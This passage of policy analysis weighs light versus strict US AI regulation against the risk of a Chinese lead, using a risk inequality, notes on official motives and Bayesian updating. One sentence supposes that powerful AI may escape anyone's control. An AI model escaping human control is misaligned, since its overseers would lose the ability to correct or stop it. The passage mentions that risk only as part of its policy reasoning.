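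There are only models and guesses for a, the share of risk that rules remove. In Gan's three-lab model, a is 28% if every lab has to put a quarter of its compute into safety, and 92% under the common limit on research, which takes years longer. Real evidence would come from the yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028. If they keep finding dangers the labs had missed, a is large, but if they find only missing paperwork, it is small. The voluntary pauses of 2026 lower a slightly, because a law removes less risk when labs already do some of what it would require.

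Measuring the gap and compliance time helps estimate Δq, the added chance that a rival leads. Δq can be negative. A security rule that takes five days to comply with and prevents the theft of a model makes a Chinese lead less likely, and light regulation is then the worse choice at any value of r. Analysts should therefore estimate Δq separately for each rule. In a bill that combines a security standard with a six-month approval process, the standard could be a good idea and the approval process a bad one.

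The hardest term to agree on is r, the extra risk if a rival leads, because it is a difference between two dangers. Someone who thinks powerful AI is likely to escape anyone's control should set p high and r low, since it matters less whose system escapes. Someone who mainly fears what the Chinese government would do with a decisive advantage can set r high even if Chinese labs are perfectly careful. Refusal tests and safety grades are evidence about carelessness, which is only part of r.

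The inequality doesn't depend on why officials chose light rules. Someone who thinks the whole policy exists to please Nvidia could still conclude, from a high r and a low p, that light rules are the safer choice. If p were 15% and a Chinese lead added only five points of danger, light rules wouldn't be the safer choice, even if officials sincerely chose them for safety.

### Mixed motives and a divided government

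Paul Triolo, who attacks the chip controls in an essay in The Cairo Review, traces them to people who worked on AI safety. He says these people first wanted to govern compute to prevent misuse by anyone, then narrowed their focus to China around 2021 and 2022. He adds that former staff of a Washington research centre, funded largely by a donor concerned with AI risk, then drove the controls from inside the Biden administration. If he is right, people in the same offices were motivated by both safety and a wish to stay ahead of China. Sullivan told ChinaTalk that he regarded competition with China as a defining feature of modern geopolitics.

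Policymakers can have both motives. In November 2026, for example, House members of both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to curb the dangers of AI without giving up American leadership. Such people will pass some tests of a safety motive and fail others, depending on which aim they put first when the two conflict. The tests are therefore most informative when the aims conflict, such as over a proposed law that would delay the labs by several months.

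Speaking of what "Washington" wants is also misleading. Agencies disagreed over the November rule, according to WilmerHale. Days after speaking in favor of cooperation with AI companies rather than regulation, the vice president joined a "Super Intelligence Force" with the Treasury secretary, under the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). From January, Democrats will run Congress while Trump keeps his veto. If Congress passed a strict law over that veto, p would fall, but we would learn nothing about the president's motives except that he had objected.

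Some observations hardly help to tell the two readings apart, because they are likely under both. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a safety motive drives the policy and a 70% chance that a military one does. The government then makes one of the year's largest policy changes by tightening the rule on rented chips. Suppose the probability of that change is 80% if the motive is safety and 90% if it is military. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.9, or 0.89, so the odds on safety fall from 0.43 (30 to 70) to 0.38. The probability of a safety motive therefore falls from 30% to 28%.

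Five such observations would bring it down to 19% if they were independent, but they wouldn't be, because many of the same officials write each new rule under the same law.

If the first years of very powerful AI pass without disaster, that will also do little to settle the argument about effects, though defenders will say that the policy worked. Someone who put p, the chance of a catastrophe from American labs, at 4% gave a 96% chance of no catastrophe from them, and someone who put it at 1% gave a 99% chance. An undecided observer who thought each equally likely to be right would go from 50% to 49% confidence in the pessimist.
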